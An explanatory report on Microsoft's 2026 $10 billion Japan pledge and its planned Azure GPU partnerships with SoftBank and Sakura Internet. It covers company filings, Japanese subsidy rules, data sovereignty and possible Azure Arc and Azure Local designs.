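# Microsoft's 2026 AI infrastructure partnerships in Japan with SoftBank and Sakura Internet

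## The pledge, the companies and the terms needed to follow them

On 3 April 2026 Microsoft announced in Tokyo that it would invest $10 billion in Japan and work with two Japanese companies, SoftBank and Sakura Internet, to widen the choice of AI computing there. Under the plan, customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform for renting computing, storage and software, would be able to run AI work on machines that the two companies operate in Japan. Microsoft described this as a future service and gave no start date for either partner. Sakura Internet told investors the same day, in *Regarding Certain Media Reports Concerning the Company* (2026), that talks were under way but that "no specific matters have been determined at this time".

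Microsoft's $10 billion pledge, about ¥1.6 trillion, covers 2026 through 2029 and has three pillars: technology, trust and talent. Technology includes expanding Microsoft's own infrastructure in Japan and working with SoftBank and Sakura Internet. Trust means cybersecurity cooperation with national bodies, and talent means training more than a million engineers, developers and workers by 2030. Microsoft gave one total for all three, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money, if any, will go toward SoftBank's or Sakura Internet's machines. Microsoft had already pledged $2.9 billion in April 2024. As part of that pledge, it promised in *Accelerating Japan's growth with AI* to bring advanced Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most used to train and run large AI models, to Azure in Japan from mid-April 2025. Microsoft's own offer therefore already included GPUs in Japan,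 and the partners would add a Japanese operator.

### The three companies

Microsoft has operated in Japan for nearly half a century, and Miki Tsusaka is president of Microsoft Japan. By Microsoft's count, 94 percent of the companies in the Nikkei 225 stock index use its Copilot assistant. Most of the large companies that might want Japanese-run GPUs are therefore already Microsoft customers of some kind.

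SoftBank Corp. is a telecommunications operator led by its president and chief executive, Junichi Miyakawa. Its ties with Microsoft predate the 2026 plan. In August 2023 it announced a generative AI alliance with Microsoft Japan and agreed to make Azure its recommended internal cloud (SoftBank, 2023). SoftBank also has its own AI computing platform, which combines GPUs with the networks, storage and software that make them usable as a service. It opened the newest part of the platform in December 2025, to rent to customers and to develop its own Japanese language model (SoftBank, 2025).

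Sakura Internet is an Osaka cloud and data-centre company that has been in business since 1996. Its founder, Kunihiro Tanaka, still runs it. It provides cloud and computing services from its own data centres in Japan, according to the company profile in *当社に関する一部報道について* (2026), the Japanese original of its notice to investors. Its main product, Sakura no Cloud, is part of the Government Cloud, the set of services that Japan's Digital Agency has selected for national and local government systems.

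Press reports disagreed about which SoftBank company had joined the plan. Kyodo News named SoftBank Group Corp., SoftBank Corp.'s parent investment company, in a report Bernama published as *MICROSOFT TO MAKE US$10 BLN AI-RELATED INVESTMENT IN JAPAN* (2026). The French agency AFP also named the parent company, in a report Channels TV published as *Microsoft To Invest $10bn For Japan AI Data Centres* (2026). Jiji Press named SoftBank Corp. in a story carried by The Nation.

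Jiji correctly named SoftBank Corp., not its parent, SoftBank Group. Microsoft's release quotes Miyakawa as "President & CEO, SoftBank Corp." AFP gives him the same title in the caption to its photograph of the 3 April meeting at the prime minister's office, a few lines above the paragraph that names the parent. The two are separate companies, and SoftBank Group (2025) listed them side by side when they set up a joint venture with OpenAI. The same announcement used "the SoftBank Group" for both, which may explain the confusion. The distinction matters because the platform that Azure customers would reach belongs to SoftBank Corp., so that company's services and accounts are the evidence of what it can deliver.

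### Control plane, data plane, residency and sovereignty

A hypothetical manufacturer of factory robots wants to train a model that lets a robot arm pick up parts it has never handled. This is an example of physical AI, meaning AI that controls or guides machines. The training data are camera footage from the assembly line, force readings from the arm's joints and drawings of products that the firm's customers have not yet released. A competitor could learn a good deal from any of these. A real robot maker, Yaskawa, used SoftBank's GPU cloud to develop a system that handles objects flexibly, according to Telecompaper's *SoftBank, Yaskawa Electric trial physical AI platform using GPU cloud*.

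A cloud has a control plane and a data plane. The control plane handles identity, configuration, monitoring and billing. An engineer at the firm who rents GPUs uses it to log in, request machines, decide which colleagues may use them, watch the job run and get the monthly bill. The data plane stores and processes what belongs to the customer, which here includes the footage, the drawings and the finished model.

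Microsoft runs both the control plane and the data plane on ordinary Azure, but its plan with the Japanese partners could divide them between companies. In the joint release attached to Sakura Internet's notice, the two companies propose that customers keep assets such as large language models (LLMs, AI models trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language) in Japan and run them on Sakura Internet's GPUs from within the Azure environment. The GPUs would come with user interfaces, management functions and surrounding services. This suggests that Sakura Internet would run the data plane and Microsoft at least part of the control plane, but the companies have not published such a division, and they warn in the release that the service's form and technical specifications may change.

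Data residency is easier to achieve than data sovereignty. The robot maker has residency if the provider stores the footage and the model in Japan and, where the contract specifies this, processes them there too. Data sovereignty is control over who can access the data and which country's law governs it. If the footage stays in Japan but a company headquartered abroad administers the accounts that open it, the robot maker has residency. Whether it also has sovereignty depends on what those administrators can do, who holds the encryption keys, and whether a foreign court could order the company to hand anything over.

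Kyodo defined data sovereignty more loosely, as the idea that data should be subject to the law of the country where they are generated, collected or stored. This test is too weak for the robot maker, because Japanese law already applies to data in Japan and the firm worries that another country's law might apply as well. On 3 April, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi welcomed the use of the partners' GPUs as a way of safeguarding data sovereignty, while Microsoft used the term "data residency" to describe the service in its English release.

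### Why Japan wants computing capacity of its own

The government's interest in Japanese-run GPUs grew out of an older worry about the cloud as a whole. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) set out that worry in its 2023 policy on the supply of cloud software, *インターネットその他の高度情報通信ネットワークを通じて...取組方針*, which it revised in February 2024. The policy covers the "basic cloud", meaning rented servers, networks and development tools, not finished applications. METI said providers with a business base in Japan had about 30 percent of the domestic market, and that their share was falling.

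Officials did not expect the market to correct this. A cloud costs less per user as it grows, and according to the policy's figures from the early 2020s, three American companies and one Chinese company already held about 70 percent of the world market. METI argued that if the Japanese providers gave up, the country would lose the organisations and engineers able to build such systems and would depend entirely on foreign services. A foreign service might then stop and halt its users' businesses, or someone might gain improper access to information in circumstances that Japan could not directly control. METI wanted domestic providers to be able to supply basic cloud services sustainably by fiscal 2027.

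Generative AI added a second reason to the argument. In *Approval of Plans for Ensuring a Stable Supply of Cloud Programs* (2024), METI warned that any constraint on the supply of generative AI services in Japan could do enormous damage, and concluded that the country needed computing resources to develop its own. The ministry also made a trade argument. Its slides *生成AI開発力強化に向けた取組について* (2024) put Japan's "digital deficit", roughly what the country pays abroad for digital services beyond what it earns from them, at ¥5.4 trillion in 2023. METI expected the deficit to grow if Japan lacked the ability to build computing capacity.

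This is a better argument for using Japanese operators than for independence in hardware. A domestic operator reduces the risk that a foreign cloud company cuts off a service or gives someone access to it. But when METI agreed to subsidise SoftBank's machine, Arab News Japan reported that the money would help pay for chips from Nvidia, an American company. A shortage of those chips, or a US restriction on their export, would hurt SoftBank and Sakura Internet as much as anyone.

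### How the subsidy works

The legal basis is the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022, under which the state supports the supply of goods whose loss would paralyse daily life or the economy. In December 2022 the cabinet designated the first eleven such goods, including "cloud programs", fertiliser, semiconductors and antimicrobial drugs, according to Hamamoto's *Data Centers, Cloud, and IoT in Japan's Economic Security, from Primary Sources* (2026), which draws on Cabinet Office material.

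METI's policy connects GPUs, which are hardware, to cloud programs, which are software, by treating advanced computers as production equipment for cloud software. METI reasons that the methods for controlling such machines efficiently are immature, so developers have to learn by trial and error on the machines themselves, and few of them can get access to one. In its guidance to applicants, *クラウドプログラムの安定供給確保に係る供給確保計画の事前申請における留意事項について*, METI also counted Japanese foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models that others adapt, as basic cloud programs.

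METI took applications for AI machines from 5 to 26 February 2024. The main conditions in that round were these:

- The applicant had to offer at least 0.75 exaflops of computing capacity by the first half of fiscal 2025 or, for machines starting later, at least 7.5 exaflops by the end of fiscal 2027. (One exaflops is a billion billion calculations per second. METI counted theoretical peak speed at half precision, the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI.)
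- Its business plan had to foresee 100 or more users of the resulting cloud service.
- The main site for managing the service had to be in Japan.
- The price had to be lower than the market price of comparable machines, so that startups could afford to develop on them.
- The project had to run for at least three years after installation.

Among the plans that met the conditions, METI favoured those with large machines that would start early, and applicants who would supply computing power to developers outside their own corporate group.

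According to METI's *Q&A（クラウドプログラム）* (2024), a company first consulted the ministry and then filed a plan, which METI reviewed, with outside experts if needed. After METI approved the plan, the company had to apply for the money to NEDO, the public agency that manages the fund, and NEDO examined the application itself before granting anything. Orders placed before METI's approval did not qualify. The sums METI announces when it approves a plan are therefore maximums.

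The subsidy could cover up to half of eligible costs for universities, public research bodies and companies with no more than 2,000 employees, and up to a third for larger companies. METI capped eligible costs at ¥7.7 billion per exaflops. For a 7.5-exaflops machine, the cap is ¥57.75 billion, so the maximum subsidy is about ¥28.9 billion for a smaller company and ¥19.3 billion for a larger one. Applicants could also plan around chips that did not exist yet. They were to count a chip due for announcement by the end of 2024 at 150 percent of a current chip's performance, and one due in 2027 at 300 percent. This raised the possible subsidy for each future chip, because the cap rose with performance.

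METI approved five plans in April 2024, including Sakura Internet's, with up to ¥72.5 billion in total support. It approved SoftBank's plan in May, as the minister announced in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Saito (Excerpt)* (2024). Both of Microsoft's partners therefore had state backing for their GPUs, and an obligation to open them to outside developers, about two years before the Azure plan. Public funding has since grown. According to JIPDEC's *令和 8 年度 経済産業省デジタル関連施策について* (2026), an account of a METI talk in March 2026, the government intends to spend more than ¥10 trillion on AI and semiconductors over the seven years to fiscal 2030. Its priorities include the research and mass production of next-generation chips as well as AI computing, so the total is a poor guide to what Japan will spend on GPUs.

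In its Q&A on the 2024 rules, METI said that a provider with its business base in Japan may apply even if it cooperates with a foreign company or receives support from one, subject to review of the particular plan. It also asked applicants to confirm that the laws where they and their suppliers are headquartered would not endanger supply, for instance by causing technical information to leak. If SoftBank or Sakura Internet sold subsidised GPU time through Azure, that requirement and the one about a management site in Japan would presumably both apply, and whether the arrangement met them would depend on who runs the control plane and from where.

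## What the companies' announcements and filings commit them to

On 3 April 2026 the companies described the Azure GPU service with very different degrees of certainty. Microsoft wrote in its English release that "domestic providers will offer GPU-based AI compute services through Azure". Microsoft Japan and Sakura Internet, in a joint Japanese release, wrote only that they had begun to consider developing such a service together. Sakura Internet attached that release to a stock-exchange filing in which it told investors that nothing was settled. The cautious wording is the better guide to Sakura Internet's commitment, because the company would have to run the machines and, being listed, has strong legal reasons not to mislead its investors. SoftBank's position is less clear, since much less of what it said that day is on record.

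### Three documents from one day

| | English release | Joint Japanese release | Exchange filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Microsoft | Microsoft Japan and Sakura Internet | Sakura Internet |
| Partners covered | SoftBank and Sakura Internet | Sakura Internet only | Sakura Internet only |
| Status of the service | Providers "will offer" it | The two companies have begun considering joint development | Talks under way, nothing specific decided |
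| Promise about data | Data residency stays in Japan | Users could work with confidentiality and data sovereignty secured | None |
| Caveat | None | Form of service and technical specifications may change | Prompt notice if disclosable facts arise |

The subject of Microsoft's sentence is "domestic providers", so Microsoft was forecasting what two other companies would do. One of them, Sakura Internet, announced the same day that it was still considering the idea. Microsoft's release also quotes Sakura's president, Kunihiro Tanaka, on "ongoing discussions with Microsoft" and "exploring the potential" to offer customers more choice, but the quotation comes well below the forecast, and the summary paragraphs don't mention the doubt.

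The two presidents also differ in the joint Japanese release. Its headline announces a collaboration, but its subtitle refers only to the start of a study of joint development. Miki Tsusaka of Microsoft Japan is pleased that the choice of infrastructure will grow. Tanaka describes even the collaboration as under study, and commits only to examining whether Sakura Internet could offer such options.

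In English, Microsoft promised only data residency, but the companies went further in Japanese. In their joint release, Microsoft Japan and Sakura Internet propose that customers could develop, run and manage their models in an environment that secures data sovereignty while keeping Azure's ability to scale. The companies have not settled who would run the control plane and hold the encryption keys, so this is still an aim rather than a specification.

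Sakura Internet's filing responded to press reports that day that it was starting to study a joint AI cloud platform with Microsoft Japan. The company confirmed the study, pointed to the joint release and promised to promptly announce any fact it ought to disclose. That promise was its firmest commitment that day, and it makes later silence some evidence against a contract large enough to matter to investors, which should have led to another filing. A small pilot might not have.

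### SoftBank's part of the record

No SoftBank release of 3 April about the Azure service has been found, so the best evidence of SoftBank's position is the statement by its president, Junichi Miyakawa, in Microsoft's English release. He said without qualification that, under the initiative, "customers will be able to leverage SoftBank's AI computing platform" from within Azure, including for work that requires a high level of confidentiality and data sovereignty. He gave no date and did not mention a contract or a finished design.

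A market-news item republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, more cautiously described SoftBank and Microsoft Japan as "in discussions over a joint solution" that would let Azure customers use SoftBank's platform directly. This description closely matches the joint release with Sakura Internet, and the item's writer may have seen a similar SoftBank document. However, MEXC is a weak source, and the item misstates the relationship between SoftBank and Sakura Internet.

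Jiji Press' *Microsoft to Invest Record 10 B. Dlrs in Japan* (2026) reported that Microsoft had "teamed up" with both SoftBank and Sakura Internet to build a system that would let Azure users in Japan complete their data processing on the partners' machines. This overstates Sakura Internet's commitment, since the company had agreed only to study such a system. The report may be right about SoftBank. Miyakawa's confidence could mean that SoftBank's talks were further along, or merely that he was speaking for a press release. SoftBank is also far larger than Sakura Internet, so a deal that Sakura Internet would have to disclose to its investors might not require a filing from SoftBank.

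### Two sets of talks with Microsoft

The companies' own words contradict some reports that gave the impression SoftBank and Sakura Internet had joined forces. The item on MEXC described Sakura Internet as working "with SoftBank to provide AI computing capacity". Microsoft Japan and Sakura Internet are the only parties to the joint release, which does not mention SoftBank, and Sakura Internet's exchange filing refers only to talks with Microsoft Japan. Miyakawa speaks of "our collaboration with Microsoft" and of SoftBank's platform, but does not mention Sakura Internet.

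Microsoft probably caused some of the confusion with its English release, which refers to a single "new collaboration with Sakura Internet and SoftBank" and describes one service from "domestic providers". The ceremony in Tokyo must have added to it. The photograph in Channels TV's *Microsoft-Japan* (2026) shows Tanaka and Miyakawa side by side at the prime minister's office, with Tsusaka, Microsoft's president Brad Smith, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi and Toshiro Ino, a vice minister of economy, trade and industry.

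The talks are separate, so SoftBank's progress is not evidence of progress at Sakura Internet. One partner could launch a service while the other is still negotiating or has given up, and the two services could differ in design, price and terms.

### The intended users and the prime minister's endorsement

In the joint release, Microsoft Japan and Sakura Internet named three groups that need infrastructure with confidentiality and data sovereignty, and for which they said Japan offers little choice:

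- businesses that develop or run large language models specialised in Japanese
- companies working on physical AI, for instance in precision manufacturing and robotics
- government and public bodies that handle highly confidential data

In the English passage, Microsoft gave the first two as examples but left out government. This may just be an editing choice. Public bodies would still be the most demanding customers on the list, because they have to follow government rules on cloud procurement as well as their own judgement.

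All of these customers could in principle rent GPUs from the two Japanese companies without Microsoft, as the robot maker Yaskawa did from SoftBank. The Azure plan would let an organisation that already keeps its accounts, software and staff training on Azure use those GPUs without leaving it. That convenience could be considerable for a large company with years of work on Azure.

Takaichi welcomed the plan on grounds of data sovereignty. In Microsoft's release, she called the ability to use the two companies' GPUs alongside cloud services "highly significant for us." According to an official cited by Jiji Press, she said at the meeting that she was delighted by one of the largest investments ever made in Japan. Takuya Hirai, who chairs a policy council's headquarters for promoting a digital society, also praised the plan in the release and said he hoped for further cooperation between the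 United States and Japan.

Takaichi spoke as if "the ability" to use the GPUs already existed, but Sakura Internet was still studying whether to provide it. Her endorsement and the vice minister's attendance are good evidence that the government wants the talks to succeed, which matters for two companies whose GPUs the economy ministry has agreed to subsidise. However, she did not say that any ministry would buy the service, so this support gives neither company a customer.

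### What the companies left out

Microsoft was precise about other parts of its pledge, promising $1 million in research grants and naming Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, NTT Data and SoftBank as partners in training engineers and developers. SoftBank's training role is unrelated to its GPUs. Microsoft also listed two products, both of which already existed in April, for customers with strict rules about their data. One was a version of Azure Local that can run Azure functions on a customer's own machines without a connection to the public cloud. The other was the option to store code in Japan on GitHub, Microsoft's service for software developers.

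For the partners' GPUs it offered no comparable detail, and neither did the partners. The gaps cover most of what a customer would need before signing:

- Price: neither partner indicated whether Azure customers would pay its ordinary rate, or whether Microsoft would add a margin.
- Quantity: the joint release describes Sakura Internet's platform as built from a large number of GPUs. It does not specify how many Azure customers could use, or which models.
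- Sites: Sakura Internet runs data centres in several parts of Japan, and SoftBank has its own. The companies named none of them for this service.
- Dates: there is no start date, no date for a trial and no deadline for the study of joint development.
- Contracts: no one announced a memorandum, a letter of intent or a signed agreement about the GPUs. It is also unclear whether a customer would contract with Microsoft or with the Japanese operator, and so which of them would answer for an outage.

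The partners' share of the $10 billion is also undisclosed, but there is some indirect evidence about Sakura Internet's. The company reported sales of ¥35.3 billion for the year to March 2026 in its annual securities report of 15 June. One percent of the pledge, ¥16 billion, would equal about 45 percent of those sales. If Sakura Internet had agreed to receive that much, it would very likely have told its investors.

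Sakura Internet's securities report lists no alliance contract with Microsoft. Its section on material contracts covers ¥12 billion of loans from five Japanese banks and a business alliance with Sojitz, a trading house, that dates from 2011. A contract with Microsoft would probably have appeared there too if the two companies had signed one and Sakura Internet had considered it material. The company expected to pay for its next GPUs with subsidies, its own funds and other, unnamed sources. Those sources could include outside money, but nothing in the report suggests that Microsoft had promised any by mid-June.

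The same test doesn't work for SoftBank, because ¥16 billion would be a small item in the accounts of a national telecommunications operator. SoftBank might not announce a payment of that size separately.

### Did the three agree to build data centres?

*Microsoft to invest $10 billion in Japan for AI infrastructure* (MLex, 2026) correctly reports that SoftBank and Sakura Internet were expected to provide GPUs and other computing resources. Its summary also says that Microsoft planned to work with the two companies to widen the choice of AI infrastructure and "establish domestic data centers", which readers could easily take to mean that the three would build the data centers together.

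The companies announced no joint construction. Microsoft listed its own expansion and its work with the partners as separate commitments. Jiji Press also separated the two, reporting that Microsoft would reinforce its own data centres "as well", and so did the trade publication w.media in *Microsoft to invest US$ 10 billion in Japan through 2029* (2026). The joint release with Sakura Internet covers access to that company's AI computing platform and contains nothing about new buildings.

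Sakura Internet has building work under way at its site in Ishikari, Hokkaido. According to the securities report, it began a ¥17 billion project for container-type data centres there in June 2024 and a ¥5.3 billion project to fit out more floor space and add generators in March 2025. Both began at least a year before the announcement in Tokyo. Sakura Internet planned to pay for the first project with subsidies, loans and its own money, and for the second through leases.

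Some of Microsoft's $10 billion will certainly go into data centres in Japan, so the press was right to link the investment to them. But it is a mistake to describe SoftBank and Sakura Internet as joint builders of those data centres.

### SoftBank after April

In its next announcement about data sovereignty, on 16 April, SoftBank (2026) said it would offer generative AI services from June with Oracle, another American company, and with SB Intuitions, which develops the Japanese language model Sarashina. The services would run on Cloud PF Type A, a cloud that SoftBank had launched in April in its data centres in eastern Japan using Oracle's Alloy software. SoftBank aimed them at companies and local governments that want data sovereignty.

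On 30 September, SoftBank began offering that cloud from western Japan too, according to クラウド Watch's *ソフトバンク、ソブリンクラウドサービス「Cloud PF Type A」を西日本リージョンでも提供開始* (2026). The Oracle arrangement thus has a product name, launch dates and two regions, none of which SoftBank or Microsoft gave for the Azure plan in April. Oracle supplies software for a cloud that SoftBank runs and sells, whereas the Azure plan would make SoftBank's GPUs available inside Microsoft's cloud.

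In May, SoftBank (2026) announced that it would launch "AI Data Center GPU Cloud", a service for developing and running AI models, in October 2026. It opened a test version on the day of the announcement. The service is part of what SoftBank calls its neocloud business. A neocloud is a company that specialises in renting out computing power for AI. The service runs on Infrinia AI Cloud OS, SoftBank's own software for AI data centres.

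A GPU cloud with its own management software might be easier to connect to Azure than bare machines, in which case the May announcement was useful preparation. But SoftBank would also have its own product to sell to the customers the Azure plan is meant to attract, which might make the plan less urgent. SoftBank has not published enough about its talks with Microsoft to show which effect is stronger.

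### Sakura Internet after April

Sakura Internet still counted Microsoft as a partner after April but added no detail about the collaboration. Bridge Salon's *ブリッジレポート（3778）* (2026), an investor report of 1 June on the company's annual results, lists several alliances. In March, Sakura Internet signed a basic agreement with Japan Business Systems on digital government services. In April, it began to study a collaboration with Mitsubishi Research Institute. The entry for Microsoft Japan, also from April, mentions only a collaboration to widen the choice of AI infrastructure in Japan.

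The Microsoft entry is probably a shortened form of the April headline, which used the same Japanese word for collaboration. It looks like a settled arrangement next to an entry explicitly described as a study, but Bridge Salon gives no service, start date or sales figure for it. Sakura Internet forecasts that its sales from GPU infrastructure will more than double in the year to March 2027, from ¥8.1 billion to ¥18.4 billion, and the report does not attribute any of the increase to Azure.

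In its June securities report, Sakura Internet told investors that its priority for the year was to keep its existing GPUs running steadily. It had not decided which GPUs to buy next, when to buy them or how much to spend. Six weeks later, on 28 July, the board approved about ¥26 billion for servers with Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs, along with network and other equipment, according to the Chinese business news outlet 界面's *樱花互联网拟投资260亿日元建设生成式AI基础设施，引入英伟达新一代GPU设备* (2026). The stated purpose was to support the company's generative AI services in general.

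The purchase matters to the Azure plan because Sakura Internet had no idle machines left. On the day of the board's decision, the company published its first-quarter results and raised its forecast for the year. Tanaka wrote on X that all its GPUs were now in use. The Toyo Keizai reporter 茶山 (2026), in *〈1年で需給一変の深層〉"GPU余剰で赤字転落"から一転･･･｢さくらインターネット急回復｣が映す国産クラウドの現在地*, traced the change to a few large contracts. A big Japanese company had taken about 1,100 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs until March 2028, and two orders from public institutions, together worth roughly ¥6.3 billion, were to run until March 2027. Unless Sakura Internet frees machines sooner, a sizeable Azure service would probably have to wait for new ones.

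Toyo Keizai was still discussing the Microsoft tie-up in that article, published on 24 August. One section covers what the collaboration means for Sakura Internet, and another covers its medium- and long-term effects. The second heading suggests that the magazine did not expect much from it immediately.

Sakura Internet's later announcements concerned other products and another partner. It launched a service that hosts a customer's own AI models in a dedicated environment on its GPUs, according to Telecompaper's *Sakura Internet launches dedicated generative AI platform for enterprises*. Sakura Internet builds, operates and monitors the system and responds to incidents. The service, offered under Sakura Internet's own name, already meets part of the need that the joint release identified in April.

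On 18 November the company announced that it had signed a memorandum with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. クラウド Watch reported the next day that the two will study cooperation on Japanese digital infrastructure for "sovereign AI" and on modular AI data centres that are quick to build, which could lead to a strategic alliance. These talks are separate from those with Microsoft. Both are at the study stage, but the Mitsubishi Heavy talks have a signed memorandum. They also cover joint work on data centres, which some readers wrongly thought was part of the April plan.

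A week later, on 25 and 26 November, Sakura Internet held a large conference in Tokyo. In the keynote on 26 November, it introduced Simple AI, a service with a flat monthly fee, according to 新野 (2026), in *さくらインターネット、AIを月額固定料金で提供する「シンプルAI」発表 システムへの組み込み用途を想定*. The service is intended for building AI functions into other systems, a different market from renting GPUs to train large models.

Searches up to early December 2026 found no Azure service launched on either partner's GPUs, no signed contract for one, and no notice that SoftBank or Sakura Internet had ended its talks with Microsoft. The searches did not cover the two partners' autumn results briefings or Microsoft Japan's statements from the second half of the year, so an agreement or launch may have been announced only there.

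## What technical documentation shows about linking Azure to partners' GPUs

Microsoft Japan and Sakura Internet have described what customers could do with their planned service, but not how their systems would connect. Under the plan in their joint release, language models and other assets would stay in Japan and run on Sakura Internet's GPUs, while customers would use applications, interfaces, management functions and surrounding services in Azure. SoftBank's president, Junichi Miyakawa, promised similar access from within Azure but gave no technical detail.

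Searches up to early December 2026 found no architecture for either partner's service. Microsoft already sells products that could make the connection, however, and they suggest three possible designs:

- A private network link joins Azure's Japanese regions to the partner's GPUs.
- The partner runs servers or Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines running packaged software), and customers manage them through Azure Arc, which extends Azure's management tools to machines outside Azure.
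- The partner installs Azure Local, Microsoft's software for running some Azure services outside its own data centres, on machines in the partner's building.

Arc fits the companies' wording best, probably with a private link to carry the data. In April Microsoft wrote that Azure's "global capabilities extend into this environment", meaning the partners' infrastructure. A network link alone would not extend those capabilities, and Azure Local seems a poor match for the partners' existing GPUs. But this is an inference from a few phrases, and the companies could combine the designs or build something new.

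| | Private link | Azure Arc | Azure Local, connected | Azure Local, disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the GPU hardware | Partner | Partner | Partner | Partner |
| Who administers it | Partner, with the customer in charge of software on rented machines | Partner for the hardware, customer for the software through Azure | Partner, with tools that run in an Azure region | Partner, with tools that run on site |
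| What crosses the link | Data, weights, prompts and results | Instructions, status reports and chosen logs | Configuration, updates, monitoring and billing records | Support logs and updates, or nothing at all |
| What fails if the link is cut | Transfers, and any job that reads from Azure | New instructions from Azure and up-to-date status | Management, updates and monitoring from Azure | Remote support and the easier way of updating |

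### A private link to the partner's GPUs

Microsoft sells private network links, called ExpressRoute, at speeds including 10 and 100 gigabits per second. The customer first sets up a virtual network, which gives its machines private addresses, in one of Azure's two Japanese regions, around Tokyo and Osaka. A carrier then connects Microsoft's network to the partner's over a line that avoids the public internet. Routers at each end exchange lists of the addresses they can reach. A server in Azure can then connect to a GPU server in the partner's building much as if both were on the same office network.

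This is the simplest design, and a large customer could probably arrange something like it today with either operator, but it delivers the least of what the companies described. Azure would treat the GPUs only as addresses on the partner's network. Customers could not use Azure to start the GPUs, control who can use them or add them to their monthly Azure bill. They would need a second account with the partner and would have to learn its tools. To turn the link into a product, Microsoft and the partner would have to add a way to order GPUs from Azure, a shared login and a billing arrangement.

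The effect of losing the connection between Azure and the partner's site depends on where the customer keeps its data and applications. A training job with its data and model on the partner's storage would continue. A job that reads images from Azure storage would stall once it had processed the images it had already fetched, and the customer would keep paying for idle GPUs. An application in Azure that sends prompts to a model at the partner's site would return errors. Microsoft builds each ExpressRoute circuit as a pair of connections, so one failed cable would not necessarily break the link.

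A private line isn't necessarily an encrypted one, and the customer has to arrange encryption separately if it wants it.

### Partner-run machines managed through Azure Arc

With Arc, the partner's machines appear in Azure alongside the customer's other resources. An administrator installs a small program called an agent on each server or in each Kubernetes cluster. The agent opens an outgoing connection to Azure and registers the machine under the customer's account. The customer can then use Azure to set access rights, apply security policies and send software to the cluster. The agent collects those instructions and reports back, while the work runs on the partner's hardware.

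Kubernetes assigns each piece of packaged software to a machine and restarts the software if it fails. SoftBank (2026) announced in January that it has software for offering Kubernetes clusters as a service to several customers at once. SoftBank could in principle use this software to create a cluster for each Azure customer and connect it to the customer's own Azure account. This would be tidier than registering one shared cluster, because the account that holds a cluster's registration can usually change the settings for everyone who uses it.

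Sakura Internet rents out whole physical GPU servers. A customer with full control of such a server could probably install the Azure Arc agent without help from Microsoft or Sakura Internet, if the server runs an operating system that Arc supports. A joint service would therefore be worth developing only if it offered more than the technical connection, most obviously a single order form, support desk and contract.

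Arc also doesn't bring all of Azure's AI tools with it. One example is KAITO, an add-on that sets up GPU machines and runs a chosen model on them. According to *AI on Azure*, Microsoft's October 2026 guide to running one's own AI infrastructure, the add-on requires a public Azure region and a quota of GPU machines there, so as documented it gets its GPUs from Microsoft. The guide also warns that a team running its own virtual machines or Kubernetes must manage drivers, scheduling, failures and capacity. Azure has a version of Kubernetes that handles more of the GPU software, but in October it was still a preview that Microsoft did not intend for production. On a partner's GPUs, the partner or the customer would have to do this work.

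Another example is Programmed Training, a service Microsoft now offers in which the customer controls how to adapt a model and Microsoft manages the machines, according to Nvidia's Salvator (2026) in *NVIDIA and Microsoft Expand Accelerated Computing From Azure to Windows PCs*. The accounting firm EY used it to adapt an Nvidia model for classifying purchasing records. A robot maker would want the same convenience on SoftBank's or Sakura Internet's GPUs, but the announcement doesn't indicate that Programmed Training can run there.

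If the link to Azure fails, software already on the cluster keeps running because Kubernetes handles moment-to-moment control locally. The customer can't make changes through Azure, and the status shown there goes out of date. The partner's own administrators could still reach the machines directly. In a long outage, the agents' identity credentials would eventually expire, and someone would have to reconnect the agents.

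Although Arc's messages are small, someone with enough rights in Azure can use them to order an agent to install software, and that software may be able to read files on the machine. An Azure administrator could therefore have a way to access the footage even if it stays in the partner's building. Encryption and the law may limit that access.

### Azure Local in the partner's building

Azure Local goes further than Arc because the partner installs Microsoft's operating system and runs some Azure services on site. When Microsoft added support for a new Nvidia GPU, it explained that the software uses Arc for management. Microsoft designed Azure Local mainly for organisations with their own machines, and its April 2026 announcement refers to "hardware they own and operate" (Microsoft, 2026). The announcement also said that a single installation could now grow to thousands of servers. Techzine's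 *Microsoft scales up Azure Local to a sovereign cloud, or does it?* gives the previous limit as 16 machines per cluster. With the higher limit, size alone no longer rules out Azure Local for a large GPU service.

In Japan, SoftBank or Sakura Internet would be the owner and operator, and the manufacturer would be their customer. There are precedents for this arrangement. Microsoft reported that FiberCop, an Italian network operator, is installing Azure Local at sites around Italy to offer cloud and AI services to other organisations. Microsoft has also worked with Armada to deliver Azure Local in Armada's modular data centres. SoftBank's Oracle-based cloud is comparable.

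#### Connected mode

Ordinary Azure Local keeps much of its control plane in an Azure region, and Microsoft designs the current version to be deployed, updated and monitored from the cloud. In December 2025, the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) listed the need for a constant connection, "for billing purposes if no other reason", among the main obstacles to adoption.

Management traffic needs little bandwidth. *Azure Local Connected Mode*, an unofficial set of training notes, gives a minimum of 1 to 5 megabits per second for basic cluster management, 10 to 50 for monitoring and 100 or more for backup. Even the backup minimum is one percent of a 10-gigabit link. A partner could therefore connect the control plane over a fairly modest line and use a much larger one, or none, for customers' data.

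If that line fails, virtual machines already running on the site should continue, since their processors and storage are there. The partner loses the Azure-based tools for managing, updating and monitoring them, and any backups to Azure stop.

#### Disconnected mode

Microsoft made the disconnected version of Azure Local generally available in February 2026. Douglas Phillips (2026), president of the Microsoft division responsible for specialised clouds, described both versions in *Microsoft Sovereign Cloud adds governance, productivity and support for large AI models*. He wrote that the control plane is in a cloud region in the connected version, but runs on site in the disconnected version, in a virtual machine that Microsoft calls an appliance.

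Setting it up takes several steps, according to Microsoft's overview of April 2026 and Microsoft's *Acquire disconnected operations for Azure Local*:

1. The organisation applies to Microsoft and shows that it has a valid reason to operate without Azure, such as poor connectivity or regulation. Microsoft replies within ten business days.
2. An administrator creates a record of the installation in Azure, selects a region for it and picks one of two levels of isolation. The region holds information for billing and support, but no metadata from the installation itself.
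3. The administrator downloads more than 250 GB of files and carries them to the site on a shared drive or portable media.
4. The organisation sets up a dedicated management cluster of at least three servers, each with 24 processor cores and 96 GB of memory. This cluster hosts the local control plane.
5. Users sign in to a local version of the Azure portal, with its own access controls, policies and storage for encryption keys.

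With limited connectivity, the less isolated option, the operator links the appliance to Azure to make updates and support easier. Traffic from the working machines and the Arc agents stays on the local network, so losing the link does little damage. With an air gap, the appliance has no link to Azure, and staff carry updates in and support logs out by hand.

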